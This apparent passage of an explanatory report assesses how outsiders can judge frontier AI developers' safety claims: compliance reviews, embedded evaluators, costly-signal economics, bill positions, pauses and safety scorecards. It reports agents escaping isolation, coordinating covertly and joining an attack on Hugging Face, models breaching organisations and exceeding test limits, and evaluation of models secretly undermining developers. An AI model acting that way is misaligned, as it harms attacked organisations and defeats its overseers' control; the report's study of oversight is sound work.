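OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published detailed accounts on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Outsiders could not have worked this out from OpenAI's website or from what Hugging Face could see of the breach.

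The attack shows that OpenAI failed to contain its agents, but investigators need internal records to tell whether the company also broke its own safety framework. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR's proposal for such investigations includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

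In a separate case, OpenAI learned in August of access to a Medicare portal and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later.

Developers have disclosed other incidents. On 30 July, according to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test. A developer with no reported incidents may have had none, missed them or chosen not to disclose them. Ranking companies by the number of incidents they disclose therefore risks penalising those that look hardest for them.

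### How a compliance review works

In a third-party compliance review, someone outsiders trust would regularly check whether a company was following its own policy, so that outsiders would not have to wait for an accident to find out. Homewood and colleagues set out how such a review could work.

The company first chooses a reviewer. None of the six kinds of firm that Homewood and colleagues considered has all the necessary skills. The Big Four accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews and handle secrets but have little experience with the most advanced AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR know the models well, but as of 2025 they had never carried out a compliance review. One suggestion is to hire both an accounting firm and an evaluation organisation.

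The next step is to turn the policy into controls that the reviewer can check. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a company that promises to keep a model's safety case accurate after release. The promise becomes a list of controls: two people are assigned to monitor the safety case, engineers have a procedure for escalating incidents, and staff review the threats every quarter. The reviewer then tests a random sample of these controls. Specific controls are useful because a word like "promptly" is hard for anyone to judge, including an accountant, though testing them takes more work than grading the policy as written.

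The reviewer also needs evidence, which Homewood and colleagues divide into four levels:

- **Structural:** organisation charts, board minutes and published documents, which set out how the company means to govern itself.
- **Procedural:** internal reports and approval emails, which can confirm that a process exists.
- **Operational:** staff interviews, message threads and direct observation, which can reveal whether people follow the process.
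- **Technical:** test results, system logs and the models themselves, which let the reviewer check safety claims directly.

A review based only on the first level costs little and exposes few company secrets, but it would probably fail to detect that a company's staff ignore its policy. Each further level supports firmer conclusions but exposes more secrets.

Finally, the company decides what to publish and what to do about any failures. It could publish nothing, announce only that a review took place, or release a summary or a detailed report. The nuclear industry's peer reviews, for instance, are confidential, though a plant may say that it has had one. A regulator or a customer would learn very little about an AI developer from such an announcement. Even in the most comprehensive version that Homewood and colleagues propose, the public gets a summary, and only selected outsiders see the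 detailed results. In that version, the company also delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

### Independence, cost and confidentiality

Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell reviewers about problems they had kept from senior managers. An audit also gives directors a way to check what those managers tell them. Competitors would benefit too. For example, Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals depends on what it can find out about them.

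A reviewer that wants to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient, especially if it also sells that client other services. Reviews require money and staff time, some of which is the same whatever the scope, so smaller developers may lack the resources for them. Reviewers can also leak secrets or have them stolen. One study that Homewood and colleagues cite counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

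By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews of their frameworks, but the reviews published so far are mostly of another kind. METR's list of publications up to 5 November 2026 includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and no compliance review of any company's whole safety framework. The five reviews examine whether Anthropic's arguments about danger are sound, which is closer to assessing adequacy than compliance. A company could pass such a review while breaking promises about its procedures.

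These reviews can still be very critical. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the survey's sample size, framing and questions. Someone who read only the February report could easily have taken the survey at face value.

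METR had less freedom in some of its work for OpenAI. When it published its evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Readers can't know what METR would have published without this condition, but they can at least take it into account.

### What became of the September pledges

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators employee-like access. Their tasks would include checking that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

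The companies then negotiated over what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had spoken of "editorial independence". Yet, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

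Anthropic's choice of Faculty as its first named partner also raised a question of independence. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic said it would pay for the work directly. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own proposal for legislation, described by The Decoder, would require an evaluator to have no financial ties to the developer, and Accenture might well not meet that requirement.

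The arrangement with METR came closer to the pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, METR takes no payment for such work, though developers have given it access and computing credits. METR still depends on the companies for that access, which they can withdraw.

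OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table is based on Anthropic's announcement, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Access | Main limit on what outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with company hardware, office space and internal systems; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
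| Anthropic, SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Limited to that task | Anthropic must approve publication |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence |
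| OpenAI, METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Records and saved versions of the model from that run | The first phase covers only one run |
| OpenAI, Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks with selected models, tests and results | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers placed within OpenAI | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

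METR can publicly challenge Anthropic's redactions but cannot reveal what they conceal. Three weeks later, this limit affected METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). AI R&D acceleration bears directly on the research threshold in Anthropic's policy. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

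METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But they can't weigh the missing evidence themselves, and even people who saw it could plausibly interpret much of it in more than one way. For now, most outsiders have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement, though this is still better than having only Anthropic's.

OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators so far fall short of what its chief executive promised. In thezvi's assessment, the four evaluators have short pilot projects and restricted contact with staff, and none is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting a weaker promise, the White House Accord, which asked companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Thezvi considers this claim plausible.

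The projects may still turn up important problems. Apollo Research will test four of OpenAI's claims, including that its models have not tried to undermine their developers during internal use. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But if Apollo learns something only from talking to an employee, it can't publish the information unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

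Evaluators who rely on interviews also need employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his characterisation and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Even if the dismissals were justified, employees who saw them may be more guarded with the next evaluator. Homewood and colleagues had warned of this problem a year earlier and recommended anonymous reporting systems, private interviews and clear instructions about what staff may share.

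OpenAI could still extend the evaluators' access. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would also examine how test results influence decisions to release models. OpenAI also has a preliminary agreement with METR on a broader study of its monitoring systems, but they have not settled the study's scope.

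## Do developers' public positions match what they do?

Outside evaluators have only just started working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and much of what they find will stay secret. Most people still judge developers by what their leaders say in interviews, essays and posts. These statements are a poor way to tell careful developers from careless ones, because both want customers, recruits and friendly regulators, and so have as much reason to claim that safety comes first.

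### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the listener can't check. In the standard model, from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the sender knows the truth and the listener acts on the sender's message. The listener knows that the sender wants the truth to look better than it is, so exact claims aren't credible. At best the sender can convey a rough range, such as "fairly safe" or "not very safe", and the ranges become fewer and broader as their interests diverge. In the paper's worked example, the truth lies somewhere between 0 and 1. If the sender wants the listener to act as though it were at least 0.25 higher, no information gets through.

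Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes how job applicants can credibly show that they are productive. Employers can't see how productive an applicant will be, but they can see how long the applicant studied. If studying is harder for less productive people, there is a level of education that only productive applicants will bother to reach. Employers can then infer from a degree that an applicant is productive, even if the applicant learned nothing useful.

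The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Suppose the public will regard any company that takes a certain step, such as delaying a model, as cautious. The step separates cautious developers from incautious ones only under this condition:

cost to the cautious developer < gain from being believed < cost to the incautious developer

If being seen as cautious is worth 100 to a developer and the delay costs a cautious developer 60, it comes out 40 ahead by delaying. An incautious developer for which the same delay costs 150 would lose 50, so it won't delay, and the public can tell the two apart. If a social media post costs each of them 10, both come out 90 ahead by posting, so both will post and the public can't use the post to tell them apart.

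A high cost alone doesn't distinguish a cautious developer from an incautious one. If the delay cost both developers 60, both would delay. The size of the gain also matters. If being believed were worth 200, the incautious developer would accept a cost of 150. A reputation for safety is probably worth most around a stock-market flotation or just after an accident, so outsiders should ask for the most expensive proof then.

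A safety step can be a greater burden for an incautious developer than for a cautious one. If it lets inspectors in, they have more problems to find, and if it has no safeguards, it must build them from scratch. Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care* adds that people who care less about an issue are less willing to accept a burden to send a signal about it.

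The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in October 2023. *Decoding Intentions* defines costly signals as pledges or actions that would hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backed down. CSET was largely concerned with governments, which might misread each other's intentions and escalate by accident, but it also pointed out that private companies lead much of the innovation in AI and may not want what their home governments want. Under CSET's definition, a company's promise can be a costly signal if breaking it would hurt the company. Anthropic's reputation suffered when it made its pause commitment conditional, though evidently not enough to deter it.

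### Positions on named bills

A chief executive risks nothing by favouring regulation in general. Supporting a particular bill is riskier, because the bill may pass. A company that already pays for outside audits would have to change little if the law required them, but a company without audits would have to start. Support for a strict bill is therefore more like the delay in the example than like the post.

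The table shows where five developers stood on three state bills and on federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state rules. The data come from the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets, which rely mostly on press reports and the companies' own statements. SB 1047 was an ambitious California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and SB 53 was its milder successor. The Illinois bill, SB 315, includes independent audits.

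| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | SB 315 (2026) | Federal preemption (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Concerns at first, then cautious support | Endorsed | Endorsed | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Disputed | Endorsed | Supported |
| Google DeepMind | Opposed | Opposed by a trade group representing Google | Opposed by a trade group that includes Google | Wanted federal leadership on several issues |
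| Meta | Lobbied against it | No public stance | Opposed by a trade group that includes Meta | Supported |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported it personally | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance |

Anthropic's record is the closest to what its leaders say, but its position on preemption has moved a little. When it endorsed SB 53, it also said federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones.

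Google's record is the hardest to reconcile with its AI chief's public remarks. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that the world must take AI risk as seriously as climate change. Yet Google or industry groups linked to it opposed all three bills in the table and New York's RAISE Act, and Google resisted the strictest treatment of general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Google doesn't control every position its trade associations take, but it could have endorsed SB 315 in its own name, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. Google's leaders also emphasize different risks. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a 2025 summit that the biggest risk could be missing out.

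OpenAI's public statements on regulation have changed so often that a reader needs to know when each was made. In 2023, Altman urged the US Senate to adopt licensing and external audits. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, objecting to its third-party evaluations and incident reporting, among other things. In 2025, Altman told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. In 2026, the company endorsed the Illinois bill.

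The Future of Life Institute is inconsistent about OpenAI's position on SB 53. In its findings, the institute accuses the company of opposing the bill, but its grading sheet lists no public stance. The sheet also quotes a letter in which OpenAI urged California's governor to harmonise with federal and global rules, because a patchwork of state laws "could slow innovation without improving safety". Readers could take that as opposition or as a plea for consistency, so such letters are worth reading directly.

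Some of the companies' objections are reasonable. TechNet, the trade group that represented Google on SB 53, argued that the bill's disclosure rules could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses, which might also worry a cautious developer. The public and regulators can therefore learn little about a company from its opposition to one bill, but they can learn more if it opposes nearly all of them.

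Political spending is another test. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI guardrails and plans to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz set up Leading the Future, which has raised over $125 million to fight what it considers burdensome regulation, including safety testing before release. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, says the company doesn't directly fund any super PAC, a US committee that can spend without limit on elections. The institute's sheets list no such spending for the other three developers, which doesn't prove they spent nothing.

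Anthropic's $20 million gift was small for the company. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, people expected Anthropic's flotation to value it at more than two trillion dollars, so the gift was about a thousandth of one per cent of that value. If the candidates won and passed laws that bound Anthropic, those laws would be a larger burden than the gift.

Critics doubt that supporting regulation would cost established developers anything. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would stifle newcomers and leave established companies such as Anthropic better off. If so, these companies would benefit from the regulation they support, and their support would not be evidence of caution. This objection is stronger against a general licensing system than against SB 53, because SB 53's requirement to publish a framework applies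 to large developers.

### The calls to slow down

By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Hassabis had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute noted that all of these calls depended on several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. No company offered to pause first. The proposals also left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

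A month later, employees of the leading developers published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One copy lists 1,171 names, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague.

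In September Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that developers must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable swarm might do. But he specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic committed to taking only one of his three steps on its own, admitting embedded evaluators. The other two, common limits among companies in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments, require others to agree.

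The other chief executives replied within days. The table draws on *Should frontier AI development slow down?* (The Indian Express), *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (Outlook India) and *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (Yeni Şafak).

| Who | What he endorsed | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Pacing the frontier, and embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Welcomes federal rules, but sees no need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption |
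| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | Thinks research is unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The essay's general direction | Details remain open; links the idea to an industry-wide standards body |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Independent auditors, and ways to make pacing "more than just talk" | The benefits of AI must also spread faster, and a handful of companies must not control it |

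Headlines presented these replies as support for one proposal, but Musk's version would not address Amodei's main worry, which is that AI progress could speed up as AI helps build its successors. That work happens inside the company and can continue while the public waits for a release.

Nobody had explained how to measure the pace either. Amodei compared a speed limit on self-improving AI to the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. The New Indian Express objected that missiles can be counted by satellite, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

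A conditional promise commits a developer to little if the condition is unlikely to be met. Even an incautious developer could safely promise to stop as soon as every rival in the United States and China does. Such promises may still be sincere. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that progress may have to slow but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so talking doesn't change what either side does. If instead each side would rather slow down as long as the others did too, talking can help, because each needs to know what the others intend. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing the July letter, which he thought helped to establish common knowledge. Public calls for a slowdown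 may therefore be useful to developers even though they don't help an outsider tell one developer from another.

Amodei's motives are also open to question. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. A general slowdown might preserve that lead. But Anthropic would lose more than most companies by slowing down alone, so what it has done alone is better evidence of his motives than his proposal.

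### Pauses, delays and a shelved model

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The Indian Express reported that training of GPT-6 Astra was paused for a little over two weeks. The newspaper reported in September that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* dates the restart to 28 August.

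OpenAI then dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Both decisions delayed OpenAI or lost it sales, so they are better evidence than a post by Altman. But they don't distinguish cautious developers from incautious ones as well as they seem to, because a company that cared only about money could also have held the model back. A model that ignores its limits is a poor product, and it might break into a customer's systems and get the company sued. After Hugging Face, OpenAI also had more to gain than usual from looking careful.

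Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was postponing the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that the company wanted at least six weeks to improve the protection of its model weights and the model's alignment, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Small-scale research continues, and Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

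According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had triggered this delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker also claims that Anthropic has put general releases of new frontier models on hold. That would be a much bigger sacrifice, but the site is a weak source for it.

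The November start date was an internal plan, so a company that was running late anyway could describe the delay as caution, and outsiders reading the announcement would not know. METR's team inside Anthropic is better placed to find out.

Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on making the next generation more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long, and calls the 14-day wait a first step. A company that waited three months while its rivals did not could lose its whole lead. Anthropic made the same argument when it changed its pause commitment.

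Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in *AI*, reported that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement. If investors reward a delay, even an incautious developer might want to announce one. But the essay announcing the delay also described how Claude had sped up Anthropic's in-house software development, and Mynavi News reported that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after it came out. Anthropic's share price therefore doesn't show what investors thought of the delay alone.

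Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* observed that Anthropic and its competitors kept announcing more powerful models after Anthropic called for a slowdown in September. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. None of this contradicts Amodei's definition of pacing, which allows progress to continue and so would be hard for any company to violate.

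Some delays are not evidence of a developer's caution, because a government imposed them. Fortune reported that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' findings.

Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. It did forfeit a Pentagon contract by refusing unrestricted use of its model. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious from outside.

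### Whether statements predict practice

The Future of Life Institute concluded that the reassuring messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not match their companies' commercial and political actions. For that reason, it called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

The gap between public statements and lobbying is well documented at Google and, before 2026, at OpenAI. Musk warns that AI could kill everyone, but his company xAI takes no position on most bills. Whether a company supports or opposes bills doesn't establish its safety practices, such as how thoroughly it tests its models. The institute's evidence also predates OpenAI's training pause and shelved model, and Anthropic's delay.

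The companies' explanations are not equally convincing. OpenAI's preference for one national standard is consistent with its support for federal preemption, and Altman repeated that preference in September when he welcomed a federal framework. It explains less well why OpenAI lobbied in 2023 to weaken the EU's AI Act, which sets a common standard for the whole EU. Anthropic's argument that it can't go far alone is plausible, but it also lets the company decide for itself how far it needs to go.

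Developers' public statements seem to sort them into broad groups, much as Crawford and Sobel's model would suggest. Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all talk about extreme risks, and those companies take the top three places in the institute's index. The match is partly built in, because talking openly about extreme risks is one of the index's 37 indicators. xAI is an exception, since it received a failing grade despite Musk's warnings.

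Mistral ranks last, and its position is the easiest to interpret. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme AI risk "distraction tactics" and accuses some large companies of using exaggerated fears to lobby for rules that shut out smaller rivals. He may be right about the lobbying. He could have said he was worried with little downside, so outsiders have good reason to believe him when he says he isn't.

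## How do independent scorecards rank developers, and do they agree?

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index ranks Mistral last. The institute wants the index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", so it reduces about a hundred pages of evidence to one letter grade per company. How far a reader can trust that grade depends on how the institute arrives at it and whether other scorecards rank the developers similarly.

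### The AI Safety Index

For the July 2026 edition, the institute chose companies mainly by how their models ranked on Arena, a public leaderboard, on 11 April. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition, although no DeepSeek model was then in the top ten.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, press reports and published test results. They also sent every company a survey of 35 questions, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains:

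- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities, and whether outsiders take part in them.
- Current harms (9) covers safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4) covers the published policies.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
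- Information sharing (10) covers published rules for models, voluntary commitments, incident reporting and positions on regulation.

Seven reviewers from universities and nonprofits then each graded the companies in the domains they knew best. They gave each company one letter grade per domain, judged against an absolute standard, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the American scale, where an A+ is 4.3, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0. A company's score in a domain is the average of its reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

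| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
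| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Google DeepMind and Meta are 0.69 points apart, the widest gap between developers ranked next to each other. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are only 0.01 points apart, so their order isn't meaningful.

Even the leaders have gaps in their testing. No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the institute looked at. Such a trial measures whether a model makes people better at causing harm. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external testing related to internal use, and it said that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company.

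The order changes most in the current harms domain, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud beat Meta. Reviewers thought Alibaba's benchmark results were better than expected, and marked Meta down for its record on children's safety, including a jury finding of $375 million. xAI failed, partly because of reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of others, including minors. Anthropic got the best grade, but reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

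The institute writes in its summary that no company scores above a C- on existential safety. That is true, but the highest grade in its table is a D+, so someone who read only the summary would probably assume that at least one company had earned a C-.

The numeric scores are safer to use than the letter grades, because OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the table and a C+ in the text. The table appears to round down, since OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. Rounding to the nearest grade would give OpenAI a C+, but it would also raise Anthropic's 2.66 to a B-, contradicting the institute's statement that nobody scored above a C+.

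The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C+ means that every reviewer gave a C+ or that half gave a B+ and half a D+.

Changes between editions are also hard to interpret. After December 2025, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but the institute had also added indicators on incidents and military use. xAI did not answer the survey, for the first time since the first edition, so the reviewers had less information about it. No newer edition seems to have appeared by the start of December 2026, although the previous winter's edition came out on 2 December.

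### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A team from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT grades only how much companies disclose about their main model and its use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and energy; 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release; and 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as usage, monitoring and rules for customers.

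Seven companies wrote their own reports on the indicators. The team wrote the other six, including those for Anthropic and xAI, from public documents, and used an AI agent to search for anything they had missed. Two team members scored each indicator independently and agreed on 89% of the 1,300 scores. They settled the rest by discussion, then sent the results to the companies, which could correct them or disclose more.

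IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), which both sell mainly to businesses. Next were Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35), DeepSeek (32), Meta (31), Alibaba (26) and Mistral (18), with Midjourney and xAI tied for last at 14. In one passage, Wan and colleagues instead give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 fit their stated average of 40.69.

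That average was 58 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presented the fall as a decline in transparency but cautioned that the criteria had changed. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team deliberately made several harder. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of what its model can do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

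The team also added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which averaged 22. The nine that returned from 2024 averaged 49, so without the newcomers the fall would have been about half as large.

Some companies did become more secretive. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, the model the team scored, and its score fell by 29 points. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, but it had also stopped writing its own report, which may explain part of the drop.

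Wan and colleagues found that the large developers' scores clustered in the middle. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very high one. Copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their training data, and competition discourages them from describing their computing power. They can more easily afford staff to write usage policies, which also earn points. The researchers had no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose.

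IBM has less reason for secrecy than companies competing to build the most powerful models. It put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and its business customers want to know what they are buying. Its score of 95 therefore doesn't show that those companies could be as open without losing more than IBM does.

In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated the December 2025 edition as the latest.

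### How far the two rankings agree

Eight developers appear in both indexes. The table ranks only these eight, from 1 to 8 on each index, and d is the difference between a developer's two ranks.

| Developer | Safety Index score | Rank | Transparency Index score | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 46 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 35 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind / Google | 2.01 | 3 | 41 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
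| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 31 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 5 | 26 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 6 | 14 | 8 | −2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 7 | 32 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 8 | 18 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation turns these differences into one number. It is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With n developers, the formula is:

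ρ = 1 − (6 × sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 18 and n is 8, so the fraction is (6 × 18) / (8 × 63) = 108/504, or about 0.21. Subtracting this from 1 gives a ρ of about 0.79. The alternative scores for Anthropic and Meta would not change any rank, so ρ would stay the same.

The correlation of 0.79 looks strong, and fewer than 3 in 100 random orders would match this well. But it covers only eight companies, so leaving one out can change it noticeably. It rises to 0.93 without DeepSeek and falls to 0.68 without Anthropic.

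The two indexes agree mostly because both rank Anthropic, OpenAI and Google above the other five developers. Among those five, the correlation is only 0.2. A reader can fairly conclude that the three leaders do better on both safety practices and disclosure, but the indexes give little help in deciding whether, say, DeepSeek is more responsible than xAI.

Wan and colleagues scored the flagship models of May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, while the institute's evidence is from a year later. If a company ranks differently on the two lists, its behaviour may have changed in that year, or the indexes may measure different things.

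### Why scorecards disagree

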